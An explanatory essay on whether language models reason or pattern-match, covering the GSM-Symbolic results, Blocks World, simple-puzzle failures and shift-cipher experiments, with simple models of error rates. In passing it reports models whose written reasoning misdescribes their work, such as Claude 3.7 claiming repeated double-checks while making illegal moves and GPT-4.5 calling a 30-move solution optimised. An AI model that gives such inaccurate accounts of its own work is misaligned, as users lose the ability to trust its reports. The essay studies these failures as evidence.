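# Noisy generalisation in language models: what accuracy drops on harder problems show about reasoning

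## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People also use them to solve multi-step problems in arithmetic, logic, planning and programming, and researchers disagree about how the models do this. A model might have learned a general procedure that it carries out imperfectly, or it might rely on patterns that fit many problems but miss others. Either way, it would do well on ordinary problems and worse on harder or altered ones, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

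Both sides have used the same set of figures. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on school mathematics problems. GPT-4o answered about 95% of the problems correctly, both in their original form and with new names and numbers. It scored 63% when the researchers added a clause that had no bearing on the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average.

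The Apple team hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and imitate solution steps from their training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the irrelevant-clause result "particularly damning" in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (2024). A newspaper column in The Star, *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* (2024), went further, although GPT-4o had got nearly two thirds of the altered problems right.

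Others thought the conclusion was too strong for the numbers. In *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that optimists expected better prompts to remove the errors, and that some people asked whether humans would also be misled by the added clauses. Mitchell guesses that many would, but the Apple team had not tested any people.

Mitchell cares about the answer because if a model's success rests mainly on stored patterns, nobody can trust it on problems unlike those in its training data. The answer also affects forecasts of AI risk. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a page on the Alignment Forum, argues that if models lack some kinds of reasoning, and neither greater scale nor surrounding software makes up for the lack, then dangerous general AI is at least one significant breakthrough away.

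### What a benchmark score counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the percentage it answers correctly. The Apple problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains roughly 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, including a test set of 1,319. Each problem takes two to eight steps, nearly all basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. The designers tried to avoid problems that share wording or differ only on the surface.

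In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, eight dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them usually makes the final answer wrong.

Answers are marked only on the final number. Flawed working sometimes reaches the right number, as Cobbe and colleagues pointed out, and a sound method with one slip scores zero. They also estimated that a little under 2% of the problems are faulty, so some of the 5% that GPT-4o gets wrong may be due to errors in the benchmark.

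The 95% figure is also ambiguous because it is an average over questions. A model could reach it by failing the same one question in twenty every time, or by having a one-in-twenty chance of getting any given question wrong. These would be very different models, and a single run through the benchmark cannot distinguish them.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, like the working for Beth's cookies. Writing the steps helps because the text goes back into the model as input, so a later step can use the result of an earlier one. Cobbe and colleagues found that a fairly small model trained to write the steps had an accuracy of 20.6%, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give only the final answer.

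A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

The chain may not record how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay, describes work by William Merrill and co-authors in which meaningless strings of dots could replace a readable chain. It also describes an analysis by Weiyan Shi and co-authors, who found that 30% to 60% of the steps some open reasoning models wrote had minimal causal effect on their answers. A sensible-looking chain is therefore rather weak evidence that the model used the method written there.

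Scores on GSM8K have risen far faster than its makers expected. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model trained on it in the ordinary way would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80%, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at simple logic and mathematics when given worked examples or asked to think step by step. GPT-4o had already reached 95% by the time OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 AI systems solved open research problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof is the subject of Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

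### Contamination, memorisation and shortcuts

A high score means less if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) explains that developers train on text from the web, which soon comes to include public benchmarks. When the training data are secret, researchers can look for contamination by hiding one option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models supply the missing option far more often than chance would predict. Models can presumably guess some options from the others, so the method is better at detecting possible contamination than at measuring how much it contributed to a score.

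Contamination is a property of the data. A model trained on contaminated data may memorise, which means it reproduces answers or solutions from training without being able to solve new cases. People do this too. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives the example of the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may once have tested a candidate's analytical skill, but it now mostly tests whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

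Changing the numbers in a question helps to expose memorisation, because a model that recites a memorised answer will give the one for the original version. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports such a test in several languages. Models gave the old answer in around 30% of cases when they did not write out new reasoning. The share fell when they did, to under 20% in most languages for the largest model. Memorisation therefore explains some of the answers, but not most of them.

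The answer could still come from a shortcut, a rule that relies on a feature that usually goes with the right answer, and so fails on problems where it doesn't. Multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount is a shortcut, and Mirzadeh and colleagues saw models do roughly this regardless of context. Unlike a memorised answer, a shortcut works on new questions with any names and numbers. GPT-4o's steady 95% on the renumbered problems is therefore strong evidence against plain recitation but only weak evidence against shortcuts.

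### Three positions

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the clearest statement of the view that language models do not reason. It argues that they perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild plausible text word by word from an enormous and inexact memory. Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle about restacking blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. The group then disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic of the problems the same. GPT-4's performance collapsed, though conventional planning software solves the disguised problems without difficulty.

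This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but it is less clear whether it relied on anything else. Scores alone could also never refute the argument, because if extra training on planning problems made a model better at them, Kambhampati would say that the training had turned planning into retrieval. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning benchmark, makes a similar argument, which *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* summarises as the view that models only seem to reason because their training data cover so many problems. Marcus restated the sceptical case in February 2026 in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, citing a new review of reasoning failures.

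Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that reasoning in the best current models is robust. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would", and attributed Apple's later negative results on puzzles to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The natural argument for this position is that a model solving an unsolved problem has no published solution to recite. This rules out simple memorisation, but the model could still be assembling familiar pieces in a new order. The chain of thought is of limited help in deciding whether it is, because OpenAI released a rewritten summary for its best-known proof.

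An intermediate view is that reasoning is partial. A LessWrong post by LawrenceC, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), objects to the assumption that a system either truly generalises or only memorises. A learner might begin by memorising single cases, then learn shallow rules of thumb, and finally learn deeper rules that cover more cases. The useful question is then how widely a model's rules apply. Recent findings differ on this. The multilingual study concludes that models "largely recompute solutions", while *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) finds diminishing gains from one model generation to the next and suggests that scaling mostly deepens memorised knowledge. The chess paper leaves open whether its result holds in other domains.

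Partial generalisation means scoring well above what memory alone would give on new problems, but below what a reliable procedure would give. Two quite different things could produce such a score. One is noisy reasoning, in which a model carries out a general procedure but each operation has some chance of going wrong. The other is a collection of shortcuts that together cover only some of the problems. A model of either kind could have scored 63% on the Apple problems.

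### Two meanings of "reasoning"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reasoning". Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process of using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the agent. But much of their evidence is about reliability. They measure how much scores change when the names and numbers in a problem change, and how much they fall when a clause is added. Mitchell's definition also combines process and reliability. Mitchell describes reasoning as often a process of several inferences, and adds that someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, which is a standard of performance.

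Whether a system follows a general procedure is a separate question from how reliable it is. A child who has learned long multiplication but forgets to carry a digit is following a general procedure unreliably. LawrenceC admits to being almost certainly unable to write out the 1,023 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake, and would write a program instead. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, is an example in the other direction. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it works by very complex statistical associations that nobody has identified, yet it works well enough to have changed computational biology.

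If reasoning means reliability, a score of 63% on school problems is enough to decide whether GPT-4o, at least, could reason in 2024. We can conclude very little from the score if reasoning means the process behind an answer, because it doesn't show how the model reached its right or wrong answers.

This helps explain why the dispute continued despite the models' successes. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Two months later the people Quanta Magazine interviewed still disagreed about how to explain the models' abilities, but hardly about what the models could do. "We are in wondrous times," Kambhampati said of the proof, but he still favoured approximate retrieval as the explanation. He now placed it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, which was a softer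 position than in 2024. Mitchell worried that a model might be right for the wrong reasons, in which case people could not tell from its correct answers where it would next be wrong. Bubeck found it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue over the reasons.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that people want a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever they call it. Experiments can test for that ability without settling what "reasoning" means. If a model follows a general procedure but makes occasional mistakes, its errors should increase with the number of steps, whereas errors from shortcuts should be concentrated where the usual cues mislead.

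## What each account predicts

The usual case for partial generalisation works by elimination. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model that had only memorised answers would fall to chance on new problems. Chance is 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and close to zero when the answer could be any number.
2. A model that carried out a general procedure reliably would not get worse on new or longer problems, as long as the working fitted within the length it can write.
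3. On many sets of new or harder problems, models do get worse but stay well above chance.
4. So these models neither merely memorise nor follow a reliable procedure.

The conclusion follows, but it is only about what the models are not doing. People often also conclude that the models must be reasoning noisily. The main objection is that a set of shortcuts that doesn't cover every problem would score the same.

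Few sceptics argue that language models are the pure memorisers described in the first premise. Kambhampati, for instance, argues that they do approximate retrieval, which could adapt old solutions to new questions. Separating noise from shortcuts requires checking which problems a model gets wrong and whether it gets them wrong every time.

### A simple model of noise

A model that has learned the correct method could still fail most long problems if it makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a solution takes n steps, the model does each step correctly with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p<sup>n</sup>. With p = 0.98, the model solves 90% of five-step problems, 82% of ten-step problems, 67% of 20-step problems and 36% of 50-step problems.

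This prediction is fairly strict, because each added step lowers accuracy by the same fraction. Accuracy at ten steps should therefore be the square of accuracy at five (0.904 squared is 0.817). Small gains per step also matter more on long problems. Cutting the per-step error rate from 2% to 0.2% raises accuracy from 90% to 99% at five steps, but from 36% to 90% at 50. The effect is larger still in a long puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi.

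In practice p varies from step to step, and the chance of a correct answer is the product of the separate probabilities. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a November 2024 critique of the Apple paper, estimated these probabilities for two small models. Each model first attempted about 3,000 plain additions, and accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. The critique then used one of the Apple team's templates, a problem about counting toys that needs three operations. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, had chances of 94.9%, 94.1% and 92.0% of getting the operations right, which multiply to 82.1%. With smaller numbers, closer to those in the original question, the product was 86.6%.

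Phi would lose 4.5 percentage points of accuracy from larger numbers alone, even if it always turned the story into the right sum. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the loss was only 0.8 points. The same general procedure can therefore be noisy in one model and nearly noise-free in another, and a problem can get harder without getting longer.

ICLR Blogposts argues that turning a word problem into a sum is reasoning and that doing the sum is mostly mechanical. It suggests giving the models a calculator to separate the two. This seems a good test, because if accuracy still fell steeply with extra steps when a calculator did the arithmetic, the remaining errors would have to come from reading the problem or planning the solution.

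Self-correction makes accuracy fall more slowly as the number of steps increases. If a model corrects half of its mistakes, an error rate of 2% per step effectively becomes 1%, and accuracy at 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. This assumes that the model can detect its own mistakes and that checking doesn't introduce new ones.

Correlated errors also change the shape of the accuracy curve. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the problems and has a 4% error rate per step on the other half. The average error rate is still 2%, and accuracy at five steps is 91%, almost the same as before. At 50 steps, accuracy is 56% instead of 36%, and it never drops below 50% however long the problems get. If mistakes instead become more likely as the working gets longer, accuracy falls faster than p<sup>n</sup>. A curve that departs from p<sup>n</sup> therefore doesn't rule out noise.

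A curve that fits p<sup>n</sup> doesn't establish that the errors are noise either. If each step of a problem has a 2% chance of being a kind that none of the model's shortcuts can handle, the shortcuts cover a problem of n steps with probability 0.98<sup>n</sup>. Accuracy then falls exactly as it would if the model slipped at random on 2% of steps, but the model will fail the problems its shortcuts don't cover every time it tries them.

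### Why an average cannot decide

Two models can both average 82% in different ways. Model A solves every problem with probability 0.82, while Model B always solves the same 82% of problems and never solves the others.

One run through a benchmark would not distinguish Model A from Model B, but a second run would. Model A is right both times on about 67% of the problems (0.82 × 0.82), wrong both times on 3%, and right only once on the remaining 30%. Model B is right both times on 82% and wrong both times on the other 18%.

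The difference matters to users because repeating a question improves accuracy with model A but not with model B. If you ask model A the same question five times and accept an answer only when at least three tries agree on it, you will get the right answer about 96% of the time.

Repeating a question isn't always enough to tell the accounts apart, because a model that depends on cues may respond to any one wording in the same way every time. A subtraction question can ask how many apples are "left" or how many somebody "has now", and the two versions are equally hard for anyone who does the arithmetic. Suppose that one such consistent model, model C, depends on these cues, and that 82% of the possible wordings of each problem contain a cue that leads it to the right operation, while the rest mislead it.

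| Model | Average accuracy | Right twice on the same wording | Right on two equally hard wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: random slips | 82% | 67% | 67% |
| B: fixed set of solvable problems | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| C: driven by cues in the wording | 82% | 82% | 67% |

An experimenter needs both tests to identify model C, because repeating the same wording would not distinguish it from model B, and comparing two wordings would not distinguish it from model A.

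Language models normally choose each word partly at random, favouring likelier ones, but users can often reduce this randomness until a model gives nearly the same output every time. Model A would then look like model C, because a slip triggered by the exact input would recur with that input and might disappear when the wording changed. To tell them apart, one has to look at the content of the errors. Errors from cues should lean toward what the cue suggests, while slips should be more common where there is more work to do.

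### How much a score should vary

The Apple team considered it notable that models' scores showed "non-negligible variance" across 50 versions of the same test, each with different names and numbers. Some variation is expected from any model that sometimes slips, and the expected amount can be calculated.

Let a test have N questions, and let the model solve question t with probability p<sub>t</sub>, independently of the other questions. A question that scores 1 or 0 has a variance of p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>). The variances of independent questions add up, so

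variance of the score = Σ p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>) = Σ p<sub>t</sub> − Σ p<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>.

Now write p for the mean of the p<sub>t</sub> and V for their variance. The first sum is Np. Because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, the second sum is N(p<sup>2</sup> + V). Subtracting gives

variance of the score = Np(1 − p) − NV.

Differences in difficulty between questions make the total score steadier, because a question that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong adds very little uncertainty.

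On a test of 100 questions, model A's score has a variance of 14.76 (100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or a standard deviation of about 3.8 questions. For model B, V is 0.1476, so the two terms cancel and the score is the same every time. A model that always solves half the questions and solves each of the others with probability 0.64 also averages 82%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 questions.

An ICLR blog post compared the Apple results with the simpler formula Np(1 − p), which treats all questions as equally hard. The actual scores tended to vary less than the formula predicted. The post suggests this is probably because some templates are harder than others, which the term NV accounts for.

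They also object to how the Apple paper interprets the rise in variance on harder questions, which it took as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult for the models. But the binomial variance, Np(1 − p), is largest when accuracy p is one half, so any model whose accuracy falls towards 50% will tend to show more variance, however it produces its answers. On 100 questions, the standard deviation is 2.2 at 95% accuracy and 4.4 at 74%.

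The objection is correct, but it doesn't support noisy reasoning either. Model C sees new wordings in each version of the test, so its scores would vary as much as model A's. A score variance above Np(1 − p) would be more interesting, because it would mean that a model tended to get questions in the same version right or wrong together.

### Predictions for six tests

The table shows what each account predicts when an experimenter changes one thing about a problem. A "less likely answer" is one that rarely occurs in ordinary text, such as an odd sentence where a common one is expected.

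| Test | Memorisation | Shortcuts | Noisy reasoning | Reliable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | Near chance on new problems of any length | Falls where the extra steps break a familiar pattern | Falls steadily, roughly as p<sup>n</sup> | No change |
| Rarer task with the same number of steps | Near chance unless the problem was in training | Large fall | Little or no fall if p depends only on the work | No change |
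| Less likely answer | Falls, with familiar answers in place of correct ones | Falls, with errors that lean towards likely answers | Little change if slips are random | No change |
| Irrelevant cue | No change if the question is still recognisable | Large fall, with the errors that the cue suggests | Small fall, with scattered errors | No change |
| Repeated trial | Same result each time | Mostly the same result each time | Right on some tries and wrong on others | Right every time |
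| Equal-difficulty variant | Fails, often with the answer to the original | Changes with the wording, in a repeatable way | Same average, with random changes on single questions | Right every time |

The column for noisy reasoning depends on what p can vary with. In the strict version, p depends only on the operation, so a rarer task with the same operations should be no harder. In a looser version, p is also lower for tasks that were uncommon in training. This is plausible for a system that learns from examples, and people also make more slips in an unfamiliar notation.

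The looser version is harder to refute. If p can fall for any reason, noisy reasoning fits every possible drop in accuracy and so predicts very little. Defenders of the account should say in advance what p depends on. Critics who appeal to shortcuts should likewise say in advance when a shortcut applies, because otherwise they can explain any failure by supposing that some shortcut didn't apply.

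The accounts may also be true together. A model could follow a general procedure on short problems and use a shortcut when a strong cue is present, or mix the two within a single answer. The study of shift ciphers, codes that move each letter along the alphabet, looked for several of these effects in one task. If networks do arithmetic by combining many heuristics, as some researchers believe, the distinction between a procedure and a large set of shortcuts becomes less clear.

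### Would better reliability be enough?

If a model's failures are random slips in a general procedure, it only needs a lower error rate. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post by eggsyntax, takes this argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. They noted that a system with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a task that takes 15 correct steps. By the p<sup>n</sup> formula, it succeeds 46% of the time. If this is the whole problem, eggsyntax argues, there is every reason to expect further scaling (larger models trained with more data and computing power) to solve it. Scaling would be less likely to help if models lacked the general ability.

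One commenter replied that larger models had not always made fewer errors per step, and that the error rate might level off. The author answered that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen very regularly with scale. This gives the argument some support, but loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could get better at predicting text in general without improving at one unusual kind of step.

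Another commenter described a task that involves two kinds of work, where a model is very reliable at the first and incapable of the second. The model would pass the cases that need only the first kind, and its average score would look like the result of random errors. The average error rate is misleading because greater reliability at the first kind would not make up for the missing ability.

GPT-4's collapse on the disguised Blocks World puzzles looked like missing ability. Renaming the actions doesn't change the number of moves, so slips at a constant rate can't explain the collapse. The post treats this as some of the strongest evidence against general reasoning, but a footnote describes the disguise as needlessly confusing. One version had objects that "feast" on other objects. Another replaced the words with random strings of characters, which a person would also struggle to follow.

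Four months later the same author published *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) in response to new results from Kambhampati's group. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early release of o1, had solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, where the best earlier result was 4.3%. o1-preview does far more computation before it answers than earlier models, so the comparison is not quite equal. The author thought this mattered little, because the question was whether a language model could solve such puzzles at all.

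The result settles that question, but it does not show that noise explains the remaining failures. If a typical plan took ten moves, 97.8% accuracy would mean an error rate of about 0.2% per move and 52.8% would mean about 6%, so new names alone would have made each move nearly 30 times as error-prone. Unfamiliar words might make the blocks that much harder to track, but a model that still relied partly on familiar words would show the same gap. In the comments on the second post, eggsyntax claimed only that o1-preview had overturned the best evidence against general reasoning, and still expected the model to have reliability problems.

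#### Simple failures

Kaj Sotala made the opposite case in April 2025, in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. Sotala collected simple tasks that models failed even though they could do much harder things. In one, the model has to slide six named pieces on a three-by-three grid into a new arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and came back, even though its chain of thought described several rounds of double-checking. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution that it described as carefully optimised, although the shortest solution takes 15 moves.

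Sotala thinks models match a problem to the closest stored pattern and fill in the details, without really processing the problem itself. If so, longer chains of thought would be of limited use, because a model can reason at length in the wrong direction. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, a post from October 2025, takes a similar view and compares the models to sleepwalkers.

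When Sotala first asked Claude how one would solve such a puzzle in general, Claude described a suitable search method. Then, given the actual puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude therefore had a general procedure available that it had not used earlier. The p<sup>n</sup> model doesn't account for this kind of failure, because it assumes that the language model has already chosen the right method. A language model that uses a general method only when the prompt points towards it is relying on a cue, even if it then carries out the method perfectly.

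Some replies to the post offered a more ordinary explanation. One commenter solved the puzzle using only written text, as a model has to, and left the mistakes in. The commenter forgot moves, drew pieces in the wrong places and at one point confused the current position with the target, but still reached a correct 15-move solution. So a solver can make mistakes in tracking the position while following a general procedure. In its first attempt, Claude lacked the ability to notice such mistakes.

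Other commenters compared the failures to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they can't see, or pointed out that people are also bad at applying what they have learned in new settings. Students who learn to solve a puzzle often fail to apply the solution when its names and appearance change. The comparison is fair, but the fact that people share this weakness doesn't show that the models' failures are merely noise.

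Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not make much difference. During the discussion he came to think that training could teach a model to check its answer for anything unrealistic or contradictory, and he lowered his confidence to 30% at most. This is a large concession, because it means better self-correction might fix most of the failures on his list.

#### What would count as evidence

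Sotala also wrote that a future model could pass all of his tests without changing his mind, since developers might simply train it on them. He expected new and equally puzzling failures to turn up elsewhere. In the comments, eggsyntax replied that sceptics had a poor record, because they kept naming things that language models could not do and the next models kept doing them. Sotala answered that people had also kept wrongly predicting that the next model would be free of such failures.

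Both descriptions of the record are accurate, and both fit either a model that reasons noisily or one whose shortcuts work on more problems each year. In *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, yiqinfu reports that Claude Opus 4.6 still made mistakes that a good high-school student would spot at once. A list of such mistakes can't show which account is right unless we also know roughly how often the model gets similar questions right.

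Rising benchmark scores, by contrast, can overstate a model's general ability. The people who write a benchmark tend to write its questions in similar ways, and a model can learn those patterns. It may then do well on new questions from the same source but poorly on someone else's questions about the same subject. A high score would reflect a general ability only if the model also did well on questions from other sources.

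One commenter added that the mistakes of different models have become more alike as the models have improved, and therefore expected the mistakes to disappear together. If the observation is right, it is some evidence against pure noise, because independent errors in two models would coincide only by chance. The overlap could come from shared shortcuts, since developers train their models on much of the same text, or from some steps being harder for every model.

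Looking back after 18 months, eggsyntax thought the evidence for general reasoning had become significantly stronger. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85%, the prize threshold, on the original version of Chollet's ARC benchmark. In eggsyntax's own experiments, models had to work out the rules of small invented worlds that they could not have seen in training. They succeeded up to a certain level of complexity, though not very reliably.

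## Experiments on a single task: decoding shift ciphers

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the term "noisy reasoning" to describe how three language models decoded shift ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and moving each letter back three places decodes it.

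The same procedure works for all 25 possible shifts and for any string of letters, so an experimenter can separately vary three things that usually go together. Larger shifts are harder because they take more counting. Some shifts are much more familiar than others because people use them online. The hidden message can be an ordinary word or a meaningless string, which makes no difference to anyone who follows the procedure.

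In most tasks the familiar cases are also the easy ones, but the most familiar shift cipher, rot-13, is one of the hardest to decode. It is hard because it moves each letter 13 places, the farthest possible in a circular alphabet of 26. Members of online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, since writers use them to explain ciphers (Julius Caesar used a shift of 3).

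The evidence on familiarity comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). McCoy, Yao and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", and checked the results by hand. A shift of 13 was over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers had to assume that the data resemble C4.

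### Decoding without written steps

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 had to decode whole sentences without writing any intermediate steps. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A system that counted back through the alphabet could hardly succeed with shifts of 1 and 3 but fail with a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded about half of the sentences with a shift of 13, and fewer than 3% with each of the other shifts.

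GPT-4 had probably never seen most of these sentences in encoded form, so it wasn't reciting them. It could have learned a table of 26 letter pairs for each of the three common shifts. These tables would let it decode any message that uses one of those shifts, but they wouldn't help with other shifts.

McCoy and colleagues also varied how likely the decoded sentence was. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and made less likely versions by replacing words and then shuffling them. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

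When GPT-4 made mistakes, it tended to write likely text. It wrote "own" when the correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", and it changed a plan to collaborate with otters into one to collaborate with others. At a shift of 10, which it could barely decode, it answered one message with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Its answers at that shift needed an average of 68.4 single-character changes to become correct, compared with 3.4 at a shift of 13.

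Why should likelihood matter when only one answer can be right? The researchers' explanation uses Bayes' rule, by which

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the code, and the second measures how common the message is in ordinary text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong message a fit of zero, so the second factor has no effect. An imperfect decoder leaves several candidates possible. Suppose "owl" fits the code nine times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely to follow "a bridge of their". The product is then about 111 times as large for "own" as for "owl". The researchers claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that a model actually carries it out.

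They also expected that people would often read "owl" as "own", although they didn't test anyone. They claimed that unlikely answers are harder for language models, but not impossible.

The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models. Four did unusually well at a shift of 13, and the fifth, Google's Gemini 1.0, scored close to zero on every shift. Anthropic's Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had a more general method than the others.

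### Adding a chain of thought

Prabhakar and colleagues studied what changes when a model writes out its steps. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest openly available model, on single seven-letter words. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and every word in the test was two tokens long, so differences in how the answers were chunked could not explain the results.

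The researchers sorted the words into five groups by how likely GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, found them. The most likely group contained words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least likely contained strings such as "xcbrouw". For GPT-4 they used 100 words from each group and encoded each word with all 25 shifts, which makes 12,500 problems for each way of asking. There were four ways of asking:

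| Prompt | What the example in the prompt showed |
|---|---|
| Standard | A coded word and its solution, with no steps |
| Letter by letter | One line for each letter, giving the decoded letter |
| Arithmetic | Each letter turned into a number, the shift subtracted, and the result turned back into a letter |
| Numbers only | The same subtraction on a list of numbers, with no letters at all |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. It averaged 32% when it worked letter by letter, and it was nearly perfect on the numbers-only version, where most of its few failures were answers that ran out of space.

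Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core abilities it needed to decode the ciphers, and therefore that it was not strictly applying a rule when it worked letter by letter. This inference is a little hasty, because GPT-4 might be good at subtraction but bad at counting through the alphabet. The numbers-only prompt supplied a formula that needs one subtraction whatever the shift, whereas the letter-by-letter prompt left GPT-4 to work out how to shift each letter.

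The arithmetic prompt is a fairer comparison because it included the formula and a table of letter positions. GPT-4's accuracy was higher than with the letter-by-letter prompt, but was still highest at a shift of 13. The formula is no easier to apply at 13 than at 12, so familiarity with the coded letters must have helped in some way.

### Difficulty, familiarity and likely words

With the letter-by-letter prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose again as the shift approached 25. The rise makes sense if the model can count in both directions, since moving back 25 places gives the same letter as moving forward one. A shift of n then needs at least min(n, 26 − n) moves, which is 1 at either end of the range and 13 in the middle.

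A small chance of error in each move would produce this sort of curve. If GPT-4 made a mistake on 1% of moves, then by the p<sup>n</sup> formula it would decode 93% of seven-letter words correctly at a shift of 1, which takes seven moves. It would decode 43% at a shift of 12, which takes 84 moves, and 93% again at a shift of 25. GPT-4 wrote one line per letter at every shift, so these moves are not the steps in its chain of thought, and any counting took place inside the network as it produced each line.

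The letters that GPT-4 wrote give more direct evidence of a two-way method. At shifts of 20 to 23, it most often gave either the correct letter or the one reached by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. With a shift of 20, for example, the right answer is six places forward, and GPT-4 often gave the letter six places back. Someone who knows the method but mixes up the direction would make the same mistake, so some of the errors grouped together as noise were not random.

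GPT-4's accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, where it would have been lowest if difficulty were all that mattered. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorisation, because GPT-4 would have seen far more text in this cipher than in any other. The likelihood of the answer also had a large effect. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

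To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors together change the odds of a correct answer. If P is the chance that GPT-4 decodes a word correctly, the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>·(log probability of the coded text) + b<sub>2</sub>·(log probability of the answer) + b<sub>3</sub>·(frequency of the shift in C4) + b<sub>4</sub>·n + b<sub>5</sub>·min(n, 26 − n).

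The term b<sub>2</sub> captures the preference for likely words, b<sub>3</sub> familiarity, and b<sub>5</sub> the number of moves. The term b<sub>4</sub> allows for a model that only counts backwards. All four had clear effects, with p-values below 10<sup>−15</sup>, meaning that results this strong would almost never occur if the factor had no influence. The likelihood of the coded text made no clear difference.

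The regression treats all the problems as independent, although GPT-4 was tested on the same 500 words at every shift. A mixed-effects model with a baseline for each word would have been more appropriate, but the p-values are so small that the results would probably still be significant. A more serious limitation is that the common shifts of 1 and 3 are also easy. Only the shift of 13 is both common and hard, so the evidence that familiarity and difficulty have separate effects comes mainly from one shift out of 25.

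### When the answer contradicts the working

Decoding letter by letter also lets researchers compare the final answer with the steps before it. If a model writes S, T, A and Z, its answer should be STAZ, but a model biased towards likely words might write STAY instead. That would be a mistake if the hidden word was STAZ, but correct if the word was STAY and the model had decoded the last letter wrongly.

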